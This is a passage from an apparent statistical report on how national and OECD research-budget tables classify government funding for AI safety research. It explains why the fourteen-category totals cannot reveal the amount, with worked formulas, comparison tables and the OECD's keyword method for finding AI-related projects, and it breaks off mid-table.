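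Germany's categories do not add up to the total for 1997 or for any year from 2001 to 2015. According to the country note in CEIC's *Germany Government Budgets for Research and Development*, this is because the research ministry had not divided an overall budget cut proportionally among the objectives. Since 2016 it has done so, and the categories add up, but a category's reported budget can now fall by its share of the cut even if none of its programmes lost money.

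National offices say little about how often they put money in the wrong category. Statistics Finland describes its measurement errors as unknown but presumably small, while Istat and Statistics Austria know of none. A better test would be to have two statisticians separately assign the same budget lines to categories, then count how often they disagree.

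## Where does government spending on AI safety research land?

The official tables do not list individual programmes, so a reader has to find an AI safety programme by tracing its money from the funding body to the national statistics. The American figures are detailed enough to show the category of a whole agency, and therefore of any safety programme it funds. For British and Canadian programmes, a reader has to infer the likely category from the classification rules.

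### How the United States converts its budget

The US government sorts its entire budget into 20 functions, such as national defence, health and energy. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistical agency, identifies the research funding in each. NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) puts total research funding for the 2024 financial year at $199.3 billion, with 53 per cent in national defence.

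The federal budget has no separate account for R&D, so NCSES relies mainly on figures that 25 agencies send to the White House budget office. NCSES assigns each research activity to one function, even if the activity serves several, and follows the codes already in the budget documents. The function assigned to an AI project therefore depends more on which account funds it than on the project's purpose.

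NCSES then converts the functions into the fourteen categories, and the matching totals in its *Federal funding for R&D plus capital R&D, by GBARD socioeconomic objectives* show how. In 2024, the general science and basic research function and category 13 both had $15,659 million, and the energy function and category 5 both had $6,140 million. Category 7 had $49,032 million, the sum of the health and veterans functions. The same matches appear in the preliminary figures for 2025 and the proposed figures for 2026.

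In all three years, the American figure for category 6, "industrial production and technology", equals the research budget of a single agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Only NIST's research therefore seems to be counted in this category. Other research that sounds industrial is in other categories. For example, the $703 million for the National Science Foundation's (NSF) directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships in 2024 is in category 13.

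Under the international rules, a defence ministry's research on civilian health belongs in the health category. NCSES departs from these rules by putting all of the Defense Department's research under national defence, except that of the Army Corps of Engineers. The health and veterans functions already account for the full amount in category 7 (health), so none of the department's research seems to be counted there. If the department funded research on the safety of AI in civilian hospitals, the American figures would probably show it as defence.

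Category 12 is always zero for the United States because, as NCSES explains, the country does not support university research through large block grants that also cover teaching and administration. An American professor can still study AI safety in working hours that her university pays for. If that money came from a state legislature, it would be missing from the table, which covers only federal funding.

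### Three American programmes

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is an NSF grant programme for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. NSF runs it through its directorate for computer and information science and engineering, in partnership with the funder Open Philanthropy. The NCSES tables list NSF's directorates but not their programmes. The computing directorate had $910 million in 2024 and, in preliminary figures, $852 million in 2025.

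NSF's research budget belongs to the general science function, so the programme's federal money is in category 13. Applying the rules would often put it there too, because no listed objective fits the safety of learning systems in general. But under the rules an NSF project on driverless trains might belong under transport, while the American method would leave it in category 13 with the rest of NSF.

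The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of NIST. It tests AI models and works with companies on voluntary standards. NIST's research budget was $1,963 million in 2025, and the centre's money most likely comes from the $787 million of that for "scientific and technical research and services". Any of the centre's work that counts as R&D should be in category 6, along with everything else at NIST.

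The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious research for the American military. One of its programmes, AI Quantified, funds research on mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. DARPA had $4,146 million in 2025, all for R&D and none for facilities. The money is counted in category 14 (defence), even though a civilian computer scientist could use the same mathematics.

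For 2026 the US president proposed raising DARPA's budget by 10 per cent and cutting the NSF computing directorate's by 60 per cent. With changes on that scale, American AI safety research could shift towards defence without anyone deciding that it should, and the official categories would not show the shift.

### The UK AI Security Institute and its grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has its own line in a published research budget, unlike the American programmes. DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26. In October 2025, the department published plans to provide £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's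 testing, research and work on technical standards.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles the national statistics from a survey of every government body that it knows to perform or fund R&D, rather than directly from these plans. The ONS's *Research and development expenditure by the UK government QMI* (2026) describes a questionnaire sent to about 140 units in some 33 departments and other bodies. The ONS adds the units' answers into department totals before publishing them, so the institute's budget is included in DSIT's total and not shown separately. The ONS also supplies some of the data to the OECD.

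The survey also covers actual spending, which may differ from the plans because DSIT can move research money between years and away from programmes that underspend. The ONS published its figures for 2024/25 in April 2026, so on the same timetable it will publish the figures covering the institute's £66 million year in April 2027.

The institute probably fits best in category 13, under natural sciences. DSIT says the institute's mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which none of the specific objectives covers. DSIT's annual report (2026) lists the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust", next to online safety and cyber security, which also have no category of their own.

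There is also a reasonable case for category 6. The Treasury argued in October 2026 that Britain will gain economically from AI only if its businesses, infrastructure and public services can withstand AI-enabled threats. A statistician who took that as the main purpose could report the institute under industrial competitiveness. Category 11 is a weaker candidate because it covers public administration, and the institute studies AI models to inform governments, not how governments work. Category 14 would need a military purpose, which is narrower than national security.

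The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. An early notice, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, put the fund at £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, so the average was about £450,000 per project. The UK AI Security Institute says a single grant can be as large as £1 million.

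These grants are easier to classify than the institute itself because they pay for research on a subject general enough to suggest category 13. Only the public money belongs there, and it comes from several bodies. The early notice listed UK Research and Innovation, which oversees Britain's research councils, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency as supporters. Both have their own lines in DSIT's research budget. Adding the full £27 million to the institute's £66 million would include private money and might count some of the institute's money twice.

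### Canada's twelve objectives

Canadian federal bodies report their own science spending and classify it by purpose in a compulsory survey, for which Statistics Canada's *Information for respondents* is a guide. They classify each programme in their budgets, a finer unit than the whole institutions that Finland classifies. They also report each programme's natural and social sciences separately, so they would have to divide the spending of a programme that studied both the engineering of safe models and the law on AI accidents.

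The guide lists twelve objectives instead of fourteen, omitting the two for general advancement of knowledge (one for research financed from general university funds, the other for research financed from other sources). A department that funds basic AI research with no particular use in mind therefore has to choose a more specific objective. Statistics Canada's *Federal expenditures on science and technology, by socio-economic objectives* (2024) uses the same twelve headings. Across them, federal bodies spent C$6,411 million on their own scientific work in 2022/23.

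Canada's international figures have included the categories missing from its federal survey. *Science and Engineering Indicators 2008* (2008) reproduces OECD data in which general university funds made up 32.6 per cent of Canada's government research budgets in 2006 and non-oriented research 8.0 per cent. If Canada still reports this way, someone has to add or reclassify money after the federal survey to produce the OECD table. A safety programme could then end up in a different category from the one its department chose.

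The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of the federal department for innovation, science and industry. Its research most likely belongs in category 6, given the department's purpose and the Canadian guide's use of "increasing economic efficiency and competitiveness" as an example. The guide also keeps the heading "electronic and related industries", which once included software development. If the department emphasised the institute's help with public policy, category 11 would be defensible.

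Statistics Canada's table has no separate line for the institute and ends before the institute existed. The next figures, which cover actual spending for 2023/24, preliminary figures for 2024/25 and spending intentions for 2025/26, may not include much of the institute's spending either. Statistics Canada (2025) collected them between September and December 2024, and the government launched the institute only in November 2024.

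### European projects and university block grants

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is a network of universities, institutes and companies that receives money from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Member states pay for Horizon Europe through their general contributions to the EU budget. The OECD normally leaves these contributions out of GBARD, so the EU's grant to ELSA is unlikely to appear in any member state's figures.

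Britain is outside the EU, so it pays specifically to take part in EU programmes. ONS's *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026) reports a contribution of £1.2 billion in 2024 to Horizon Europe and Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. The Horizon Europe payment could be included in Britain's GBARD because it goes to a research programme, whereas Germany's share of the same programme would normally be left out of German GBARD. If money from both countries paid for the same ELSA experiment, only the British part might appear in a national total.

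Even then, no one could find ELSA in the British figures. The ONS has only a total for the £1.2 billion, without the breakdowns it publishes for departments, so it keeps the sum separate from DSIT's spending. Category 13 would be a natural place for a contribution to research in general, but that is a guess, and the category would not show the purpose of any individual project.

University staff can also study AI safety without a grant for it. British universities receive block grants from public funding bodies, and the research part of these grants belongs in category 12. The funding bodies spent £3.4 billion on R&D in 2024, according to the ONS. The largest, Research England, has a budget of £2,359 million for 2025/26, though some of that may not be block grants.

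The amount of block funding that goes to AI safety may not be trivial. DSIT plans to keep the "balance of dual support", the ratio of block funding to project grants, at 64 pence to the pound. If safety researchers drew on the two sources in that proportion, £1 million of project grants would come with about £640,000 of block funding. The proportion for AI could be quite different, since the ratio covers every subject.

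In the table, "documented" means that NCSES assigns all of the agency's research to that category in its totals, while "inferred" means that the category follows from the international rules. Where official figures have no line for a programme, the table gives the line that likely contains it.

| Programme | Who pays | Budget line and latest amount | Is it all R&D? | Likely category | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
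| UK AI Security Institute | DSIT | Own line: £60m for 2026/27, before the extra £120m | DSIT budgets it as R&D, but some is testing | 13, possibly 6 | Inferred: no specific objective fits |
| Alignment Project grants | British and foreign public bodies, companies, charities | Joint fund: £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI | Probably | 13 for the British public share | Inferred: general research |
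| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with a philanthropic partner | Within the computing directorate's $852m for 2025 | Nearly all | 13 | Documented for NSF |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST | Probably within $787m for research and services in 2025 | Probably not | 6 | Documented for NIST |
| AI Quantified | DARPA | Within DARPA's $4,146m for 2025 | Yes | 14 | Documented for the Defense Department |
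| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | No separate line in Statistics Canada's table | Probably not | 6, possibly 11 | Inferred: industrial purpose |
| ELSA | EU | Horizon Europe, outside national budget lines | Nearly all | None in member states | Inferred: general EU contributions do not count |
| British university staff's own research | Research England and similar bodies | Within £3.4bn for all subjects in 2024 | The research part | 12 | Inferred: convention on block grants |

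### The same kind of work in different categories

The British and American institutes do similar work, testing new AI models and helping to develop standards. But the British institute is probably in category 13, which covers general science, and the American one in category 6, which covers industrial technology. Someone comparing the two countries' tables might therefore not realize that both governments were funding similar work.

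A single department's R&D budget can be split between several objectives. In 2024 the US Department of Energy's Office of Science had $8,203 million in category 13 (general advancement of knowledge), and the department's energy programmes had $5,927 million in category 5. Its weapons, naval reactor and related programmes had another $6,690 million under defence, including $433 million for nonproliferation. A national laboratory's test of whether a language model could help someone build a nuclear bomb would count as defence if the nonproliferation office paid for it, and as general advancement of knowledge if the Office of Science did.

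The spending Britain announced in October 2026 would also fall into several categories. The additional money for the AI Security Institute probably belongs in category 13 or 6. The package also included £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs, which fits category 11, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, which fits health. The laboratory will mostly use AI for safety rather than study the safety of AI, so whether to count it would depend on how AI safety research is defined.

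Some of this splitting is informative. DARPA pays for AI assurance because the military wants systems it can rely on, and readers interested in government priorities should be able to see that defence purpose. The American figures are less helpful on civilian purposes, where the category mostly reflects which agency Congress chose to fund. Holbrook and Wixted presented evidence from the 2000s that classifications by purpose can turn into lists of departments. An industrial category that matches one agency's budget for three years is a recent and rather extreme example.

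The American method, which relies on agencies' budget codes, is consistent but loses some accuracy about purpose. Two statisticians would always place the NIST centre in the same category, but they could easily disagree about the British institute. The method works well for tracking large agencies over many years, but poorly for identifying a small subject that several agencies fund.

Reorganisations cause a similar problem in Britain. The ONS warns that responsibility for some research can move between departments, which makes comparisons of departments over time unreliable.

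### Testing and standards

DSIT puts the AI Security Institute's whole allocation in its research budget. By July 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models, and had built Inspect, a free software platform for testing AI models. Some of its tests may not count as R&D, because the ONS excludes routine testing.

The people who fill in the questionnaire must first decide how much of the testing is routine. The ONS gives them detailed notes, compares their answers with earlier ones and, where possible, checks them against published accounts. Whatever they decide, readers cannot tell from the published figures how much safety testing the government paid for.

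However, AI testing is rarely completely routine. A new model may behave differently from earlier ones, detect that it is being tested, or fail in a way that forces researchers to redesign the test. An institute could therefore honestly report most of its work as research.

The ONS reports spending on knowledge transfer separately from R&D. This spending, £315 million in 2024, covers activities such as consultancy, demonstrations and specialist training. If the institute taught officials from other countries how to use Inspect, the cost might be counted as knowledge transfer rather than R&D.

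Work on standards is even harder to place. Working out how to measure whether a model deceives its users would be research, but meeting companies to agree on the wording of a voluntary standard probably would not. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is supposed to do both. NCSES excludes non-R&D activities but relies on agencies to report how much of their funding qualifies, so NIST's judgement largely determines how much of the centre's funding is counted in category 6.

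The American rules for military testing are more specific. NCSES leaves out of its R&D count $50.6 billion of the Pentagon's 2024 budget for developing systems that are already in use or approved for full production, and $872 million for pilot programmes in software and digital technology. It includes $337 million for operational testing and evaluation. A safety test of an AI-guided drone could therefore count as R&D if the testing office paid for it, but not if the money came from the budget for upgrading drones already in service.

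Canada keeps a better record of what falls outside R&D. Its survey also covers spending on "related scientific activities", which include studies that answer a specific, immediate question for policymakers without seeking new knowledge. Departments report R&D and related activities separately for each objective. If the Canadian AI Safety Institute assessed a chatbot so that a minister could decide whether to allow it in schools, the assessment might count as a related activity rather than R&D, but the survey would still include its cost.

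Only the R&D part of the Canadian survey is comparable with GBARD. The C$6,411 million figure for 2022/23 includes related activities and excludes research that federal bodies paid outsiders to do, so comparing it with another country's GBARD would be misleading. But the survey shows that a statistical office can exclude testing from R&D and still record it.

### Money that no country counts

Under the OECD's rules, government figures would include only the public contributions to the Alignment Project. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the project's £27 million, so the British government's share is at most £21.4 million. The share is probably smaller, because the UK AI Security Institute also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia among the fund's supporters.

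The ONS's usual measure accounts for such partnerships by subtracting the money a body receives for R&D from what it spends. Suppose the British institute awarded £10 million in grants after receiving £2 million from a company and £1 million from the Canadian government. Its net spending would be £7 million. Canada could report its £1 million as a payment for research abroad, and the company's £2 million would be in neither country's GBARD. The result would be the same if the company paid the researchers directly, though the British institute would then have no company money to subtract.

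The rule also applies to money from charities. Open Philanthropy's contribution to NSF's safety programme came from outside the federal budget, so it should not be included in American GBARD. Because the grants NSF announces can be worth more than the public money behind them, counting them in full would overstate public funding.

Contributions in kind can exceed public funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is investing. The credits are not a budget allocation, so they do not belong in GBARD. If other safety programmes also came to depend on free access to models, GBARD would capture a shrinking share of their resources.

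It makes sense to leave out a company's gift, which is not public spending. From a taxpayer's point of view, it is harder to justify leaving out EU grants, which are public money even though they appear in no national research budget. A complete figure for public spending on AI safety research in Europe would add the EU's own grants to the national totals, counting Britain's contribution to Horizon Europe only once.

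Surveys of organizations that perform research can capture some of the spending that GBARD misses. A university that received money from ELSA or OpenAI should report the research it performed, and GERD should include that spending under foreign or business funding. However, the foreign and business totals would still not separate AI safety from the university's other research.

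## Why can the amount not be recovered from the published tables?

The published tables give a total for each of the fourteen categories but do not show how much of each total pays for AI safety research. To calculate the overall amount, a reader would need that figure for every category, and neither year-to-year changes nor the breakdown by field of research provides it.

### The latest totals

EU governments allocated €130.2 billion to R&D in 2025, or €288.9 per inhabitant, according to Eurostat's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years* (2026). The total has grown in euros but fallen as a share of GDP, from 0.77 per cent in 2021 (the figure in an older Eurostat article) to 0.69 per cent in 2025.

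The table below lists the shares Fabbri reports for the five categories. Each amount is the category's share multiplied by the total, and the last column shows how large an extra €50 million for AI safety would be relative to that amount.

| Category | Share of EU GBARD, 2025 | Amount | €50 million as a share of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12. General university funds (GUF) | 37.3% | €48.6bn | 0.10% |
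| 13. General advancement of knowledge from other sources | 18.4% | €24.0bn | 0.21% |
| 6. Industrial production and technology | 9.5% | €12.4bn | 0.40% |
| 7. Health | 6.7% | €8.7bn | 0.57% |
| 14. Defence | 5.8% | €7.6bn | 0.66% |
| The other nine together | 22.3% | €29.0bn | 0.17% |
| All fourteen | 100% | €130.2bn | 0.04% |

More than half of the money is in categories 12 and 13, which are not tied to a specific purpose. The balance is different across the OECD, largely because the United States spends so much on military research. The OECD (2025) put defence at $107.7 billion in 2023, health at $87.8 billion and category 13 at $73.2 billion, adjusted for differences in prices. In the EU, category 13 is about three times the size of defence.

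OECD governments' research budgets fell by 4.1 per cent in real terms in 2024, after growing by 0.7 per cent in 2023. General university funds were one of the few exceptions, growing by 2.1 per cent. For the nine countries that had reported 2025 budgets by March 2026, the OECD (2026) found a further fall of more than 5 per cent, including 7.9 per cent in the United States.

### Fourteen missing shares

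The problem can be written as a formula. Let Gₖ be the published total for category k, and let sₖ be the share of that total that pays for AI safety research. The amount of safety research within GBARD, S, is then:

S = Σ Gₖ·sₖ = G₁s₁ + G₂s₂ + … + G₁₄s₁₄

For example, if 0.2 per cent of the EU's category 13 paid for safety research, that category would contribute €24.0 billion × 0.002, or about €48 million. The other thirteen categories would each add their own amount.

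The tables contain every G but none of the s values. Without further evidence, each share s could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so S could be anywhere from zero to the full €130.2 billion.

Every amount in between fits the tables equally well, because any amount is some share of the total budget, and AI safety research could have that same share in all fourteen categories. A share of 0.1 per cent gives €130 million and a share of 1 per cent gives €1.3 billion, and the published figures are the same in both cases. The shares could also differ between categories. For example, the €130 million could all be in defence, where it would make up 1.7 per cent of the category.

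We can rule out that European governments spend their entire research budgets on AI safety, but only from general knowledge of what governments fund. The tables contain no evidence against it. Documents about individual programmes can also raise the lower limit. If a government is known to have budgeted €20 million for research at a safety institute, S for that country must be at least €20 million.

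Lowering the upper limit is much harder, because that requires evidence about all the other research in the budget. Even if an expert were confident that AI safety made up no more than 1 per cent of any category, S for the EU could still be anything from zero to €1.3 billion. That range is too wide to show whether governments treat the subject as a priority or barely fund it.

Guessing the shares does not work well because the categories are large. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the share for category 12 changes the estimate by €49 million, as much as the budget of a substantial national programme. A guess for category 12 would also have the least evidence behind it, because universities decide how to use their block grants.

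### Two countries with the same table

Imagine two countries, A and B, that each have a research budget of 10,000 million and publish identical tables.

| Category | Published total in both countries (millions) | Safety research in A | Safety research in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12. General university funds | 3,700 | 2 | 10 |
| 13. General advancement of knowledge from other sources | 1,800 | 3 | 50 |
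| 6. Industrial production and technology | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
| 7. Health | 700 | 0 | 5 |
| 14. Defence | 600 | 0 | 12 |
| The other nine together | 2,200 | 0 | 3 |
| All fourteen | 10,000 | 5 | 100 |

Two countries can have the same published R&D budget for every objective and still spend very different amounts on AI safety, because the tables give only the total for each objective. In country B, the research council might run a large programme on alignment, the industry ministry might pay for an institute that studies the reliability of AI models, and the defence ministry might fund work on keeping drones under control. Country A might spend the same sums on telescopes, batteries and submarines, and its only safety research might be a few small grants and some professors' own projects. B could then be spending twenty times as much on AI safety as A.

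Both countries have followed the *Frascati Manual*, counted only real R&D and put every programme in the right category. More careful classification would therefore not reveal the difference, although it would make the fourteen totals more accurate.

A common shortcut is to apply the same percentage to every country. An analyst who assumed that 1 per cent of each budget went to AI safety would get 100 million for both countries, which is correct for B but twenty times too high for A. The analyst would also wrongly conclude that the two governments gave the subject equal priority.

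Using category 13 as a rough indicator of AI safety funding can even rank countries in the wrong order. If A built another telescope for 200 million, its category 13 total would rise to 2,000 million and overtake B's. A would then rank ahead, although its safety grants in that category would still be 3 million, compared with B's 50 million.

### Watching a category over time

A reader cannot recover the amount from changes over time either. A big new safety programme might show up as a jump in a category's total, but spending on everything else in the category can change at the same time, and the tables show only the combined change.

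If EU governments together added €50 million in safety grants to category 13, the category would grow by 0.2 per cent. If the rest of it grew by 2.4 per cent, as the EU's whole research budget did in 2025, that would add about €560 million, eleven times as much. To detect the safety grants, a reader would already have to know how much the other research grew, to within a fraction of a percentage point.

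Using a longer period does not solve this. Category 13 grew from 17.3 per cent of EU GBARD in 2021 to 18.4 per cent in 2025, or from about €19.3 billion to €24.0 billion. Several governments set up AI safety institutes during those years, but even if safety research in the category had grown from nothing to €200 million, it would account for only about 4 per cent of the increase.

Cuts to other programmes can also hide a rise in safety funding. The OECD reports that Canada's 2025 budget provided new money for research on AI, defence and energy while the government was cutting federal departments' spending, including on science. If a department cut 30 million from its older programmes and started a 30 million safety programme with the same objective, the total for that objective would not change.

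#### Revisions

Later revisions to the figures can be much larger than a safety programme. BTA's *Bulgaria Has EU's Second Lowest Government R&D Budget per Capita in 2024* gives Eurostat's first figure for 2024 as €127,916 million. A year later, Eurostat revised this to €127,144 million. The €772 million difference is about fifteen times the imagined €50 million. A revision of the same proportion, 0.6 per cent, would have changed category 13 by about €145 million.

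The EU total is not always revised so heavily. EU Reporter's *EU governments increased R&D allocations by 5% in 2023* gives a first figure of €123,684 million for 2023, and a year later BTA reported €123,675 million. That €9 million revision is smaller than a €50 million programme, but a reader looking at a new figure cannot know whether it will later change by €9 million or by €772 million.

Large amounts can also move between categories without changing the total. In March 2023 Eurostat put the defence share of the EU's 2021 budgets at 3.9 per cent. That August, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported new Eurostat data showing a share of 2.6 per cent for the same year. The total for 2021 was €111,393 million both times, so the defence figure was about €1.4 billion lower in the August data. Either countries had revised their figures or one of the two percentages was a mistake.

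This change also moved the apparent jump in defence research by a year. The March article described a significant increase in 2021, from 2.3 to 3.9 per cent. In the August data, the significant increase came in 2022, from 2.6 to 4.2 per cent.

Early figures can be wrong even about the direction of a change. In March 2025 the OECD used data from ten countries to project that government research budgets had grown by 0.5 per cent in 2024. A year later, with fuller data, it reported that they had fallen by 4.1 per cent.

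Waiting for final figures removes most of this uncertainty, but even a perfectly accurate change in category 13 would combine safety research with everything else in the category. Changes in method complicate the figures further. *Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD indicator)*, from Greece's national documentation centre (EKT), reports a break in the Greek figures in 2023 that mainly affected project funding, which is how governments pay for much of their safety research.

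#### Small countries

The method is more likely to work in a small country, where one programme can be a noticeable share of the budget. Bulgaria's total GBARD for 2025 was 593.9 million leva (about €304 million), according to its National Statistical Institute. A €50 million safety programme would have been about a sixth of that.

But the Bulgarian total also rose by 22.9 per cent in 2025, so a large increase there is not unusual enough to indicate a particular programme. Even in Finland, where the budget is nearly €2.9 billion, a routine correction can be half the size of such a programme. Statistics Finland's *Government R&D funding in the state budget 2025* raised the 2025 total by €25.4 million.

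Even if a jump was obvious, the tables would not show that spending on AI safety had caused it. A reader would have to look for an explanation in the budget itself or in a ministry's announcement. Those documents would probably state the programme's cost, so the reader would not need to estimate it from the tables.

### Why the breakdown by field does not help

The six fields within categories 12 and 13 seem to narrow the search for AI safety funding, since most technical work on AI safety belongs in natural sciences.

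In the formula, though, the breakdown replaces one total and one unknown share with six smaller totals, each with its own unknown share. The possible range for S is therefore as wide as before.

Even a separate line for computer science would not isolate AI safety research, because it would include databases, computer graphics and ordinary AI research. It would also leave out the 44 per cent of EU GBARD outside the two general categories.

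Some of the amounts for fields are also estimates. Statistics Iceland uses coefficients to split the general advancement of knowledge among fields, so each field's figure depends on an assumed proportion. Suppose a country used this method with a coefficient of 30 per cent for natural sciences, and its research council spent an extra 10 million on computer scientists studying AI safety. Unless someone updated the coefficients, the tables would show natural sciences rising by only 3 million and other fields, such as medicine and history, rising by a total of 7 million.

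### Why defence reveals least

Defence is a worse place to look than category 13, even though it is less than a third as large in the EU. Because of its smaller size, an extra €50 million would raise the defence total by 0.66 per cent, compared with 0.21 per cent for category 13, but three other features of the defence category more than cancel out this advantage.

One reason is that defence research is growing quickly. In 2024 it rose by 11.5 per cent in real terms in the EU and by 17.9 per cent in Japan, according to the OECD. Growth of 11.5 per cent on the EU's current €7.6 billion of defence research would be about €870 million, and a reader would have to find €50 million of safety research within that increase.

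The amount of defence research is also unclear. ERA Portal Austria's *EDA Defence Data 2025-2026 show that EU R&D defence spending continues* (2026) reports a European Defence Agency estimate of €17 billion for member states' defence R&D in 2025, more than twice the €7.6 billion implied by the budget statistics. Both figures may well be correct, since military accounts often use a broader definition of development than the *Frascati Manual*, and spending can differ from budget allocations. But even an accurate estimate of the safety share would give very different amounts depending on which total it was applied to.

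Finally, governments keep some military programmes secret. Readers can often find what the tables leave out about a civilian institute in grant announcements or annual reports. But a ministry studying how an enemy might take control of its drones has good reason not to publish the project's name or budget.

### Could unpublished national data solve the problem?

The missing information may still exist in unpublished records. A statistical office calculates its fourteen totals from more detailed records, called micro-data, which can include individual budget lines, questionnaire answers, and the R&D coefficient and category the office gave each item. In principle, an office could go back to these records and add up everything related to AI safety.

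Whether this would work depends on what the records contain. For each item j, let bⱼ be the amount in the budget, cⱼ the R&D coefficient and tⱼ the share of the research that is about AI safety. The total is then:

S = Σ bⱼ·cⱼ·tⱼ

For instance, if a programme costs 20 million, 60 per cent of it is R&D and a quarter of that R&D is about safety, it adds 3 million to S. An office needs b and c to compile GBARD, so it should already have them. It has no reason to collect t, because GBARD requires only one main purpose for each item. The table compares what the two tasks need.

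| | Enough to compile GBARD | Needed to find AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An agency, an institute or a programme | A project, or a programme on a single subject |
| Description | Enough to choose one of fourteen purposes | Enough to tell whether the research is about safety |
| Shares | The part of the item that is R&D | Also the part of that R&D that is about safety |
| Timing | The amount in the budget | Also the grants later made from that amount |
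| Joint programmes | The government's own contribution | Also a way to match each contribution to the shared project |
| University block grants | An estimate of the research part | The subjects that university staff actually work on |

All offices would also have to use the same definition of AI safety research. If one included cyber security and another did not, their results could differ greatly even if both had excellent records.

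Existing records probably meet some of these needs in some countries. Austria already publishes part of the material in the table of research funding that accompanies its federal budget. Statistics Austria's *R&D funding in public budgets* puts the federal total for 2026 at €4.820 billion. A reader could find a safety institute in such a table if it had its own line, but if the money went through a general research fund, the table would probably show only the payment to the fund.

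Finland's records are probably less useful for this purpose, because its office classifies whole institutions. The office's files might show that an institute received 40 million and had an R&D coefficient of 0.9, but not what it studied. Finding that out would require asking the institute, which would amount to collecting new data.

Timing is a more basic obstacle. When parliament votes 500 million for a research council, the council may not yet have invited applications for much of that money. Even a detailed record made then cannot show how much will go to AI safety. The office would have to wait until the council had chosen its projects and then link each grant to the budget it came from. The result would also differ slightly from GBARD, which measures intended spending.

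Offices with good project records could use unpublished data to make a reasonable estimate of the AI safety research that governments fund through specific grants and programmes. Each office would have to read the project descriptions, or have software read them, and decide how to count projects that are only partly about safety.

Even then, the safety share of university block grants would remain unknown, because no ministry decides which subjects they support. Finding it would mean asking universities how their staff divide their time among subjects narrower than the usual broad fields. Without such a survey, the safety share of €48.6 billion of the EU's 2025 total would be unknown, even with perfect records for the other thirteen categories.

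## Can other official methods estimate the missing amount?

Official bodies have tried two ways to measure the AI research that budget tables do not show. One is to read the descriptions of individual projects and add up the grants for those about AI. The other is to multiply a large spending total by an estimated AI share. Both have produced figures for AI research in general, but not for AI safety.

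### Finding AI projects by their wording

Research funders usually keep a short abstract of each project they support. The OECD has tested whether it could use these abstracts to measure government funding for AI research. In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) searched 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. Their study was the pilot for Fundstat, the OECD's database of individual government-funded research projects.

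The American databases were those of the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Others came from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Spain. The thirteenth was CORDIS, the European Commission's record of EU-funded projects.

The team counted a project as AI-related if it developed AI tools or used existing ones to contribute something new to another field. This definition is broad enough that a cancer study using an image-recognition program could count, even if nobody on the project did research on AI itself.

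OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* explains why it uses a list of search terms instead of a survey of funders. A survey needs fixed definitions, and AI changes so quickly that the definitions could be out of date by the time funders receive the survey. The list is easier to update, and an analyst can also apply the updated version to old projects.

To build its list, the team first combined some of the NIH's medical subject headings with AI terms from an earlier research paper. It then used word2vec, a program that turns each term into a vector (a long list of numbers) based on the words that tend to appear near it. Terms used in similar ways get similar vectors.

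A common measure of the similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Real word vectors usually contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "machine learning" is (4, 3), "deep learning" is (3, 4) and "harvest" is (−3, 4). Each vector has a length of 5. The two AI terms have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while "machine learning" and "harvest" have a similarity of 0.

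The team compared the words in AI journals with its starting list, added those with very similar vectors, and removed any that were too ambiguous. It then repeated the search in the funding databases, because grant applicants may describe their work differently from people writing for journals.

Finally, the team divided the terms into core and non-core. "Machine learning" and "computer vision" were core terms because they almost always refer to AI. "Neural network" was non-core because it can also mean a network of brain cells. A project counted as AI-related if its abstract contained at least one core term or at least two non-core terms. An abstract about neural networks in mice would not count unless it also contained another term from the list.

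Some funders do not make their databases public. The OECD sends these funders the code, and they run it themselves and return only the results. In principle, a defence ministry could use the same arrangement to count its AI safety projects without revealing what they were.

### What the pilot found

The OECD found $207 million of AI-related funding in 2001 and almost $3.6 billion in 2019, about seventeen times as much. These figures somewhat overstate the growth because some databases did not cover the whole period. Among funders with data for every year from 2008 to 2018, the amount rose from $525 million to $2.2 billion, or about 15 per cent a year, compared with 17 per cent a year for all funders from 2001 to 2019.

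A few large funders strongly affected the total, so it is a poor guide to how a typical government funded AI. The two American agencies provided more than three quarters of all the AI funding the team found. Cuts to EU funds were enough to lower the combined figure in 2006 and 2007, and the EU's AI funding doubled in 2019.

The shares for individual funders are more useful because they are the same kind of number as the missing shares in the recovery formula, except that they are for AI rather than AI safety, and for funders rather than categories. In 2019 the NSF, the British research councils, the Dutch Research Council and the British innovation agency Innovate UK each spent between 10 and 15 per cent of their research money on AI projects.

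The team also looked at what the AI projects were about. It used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical technique that finds groups of words which often occur together and treats each group as a topic. After running it separately on each funder's projects, the team compared the results by hand and settled on 21 topics, which it arranged under five themes:

| Theme | Examples |
|---|---|
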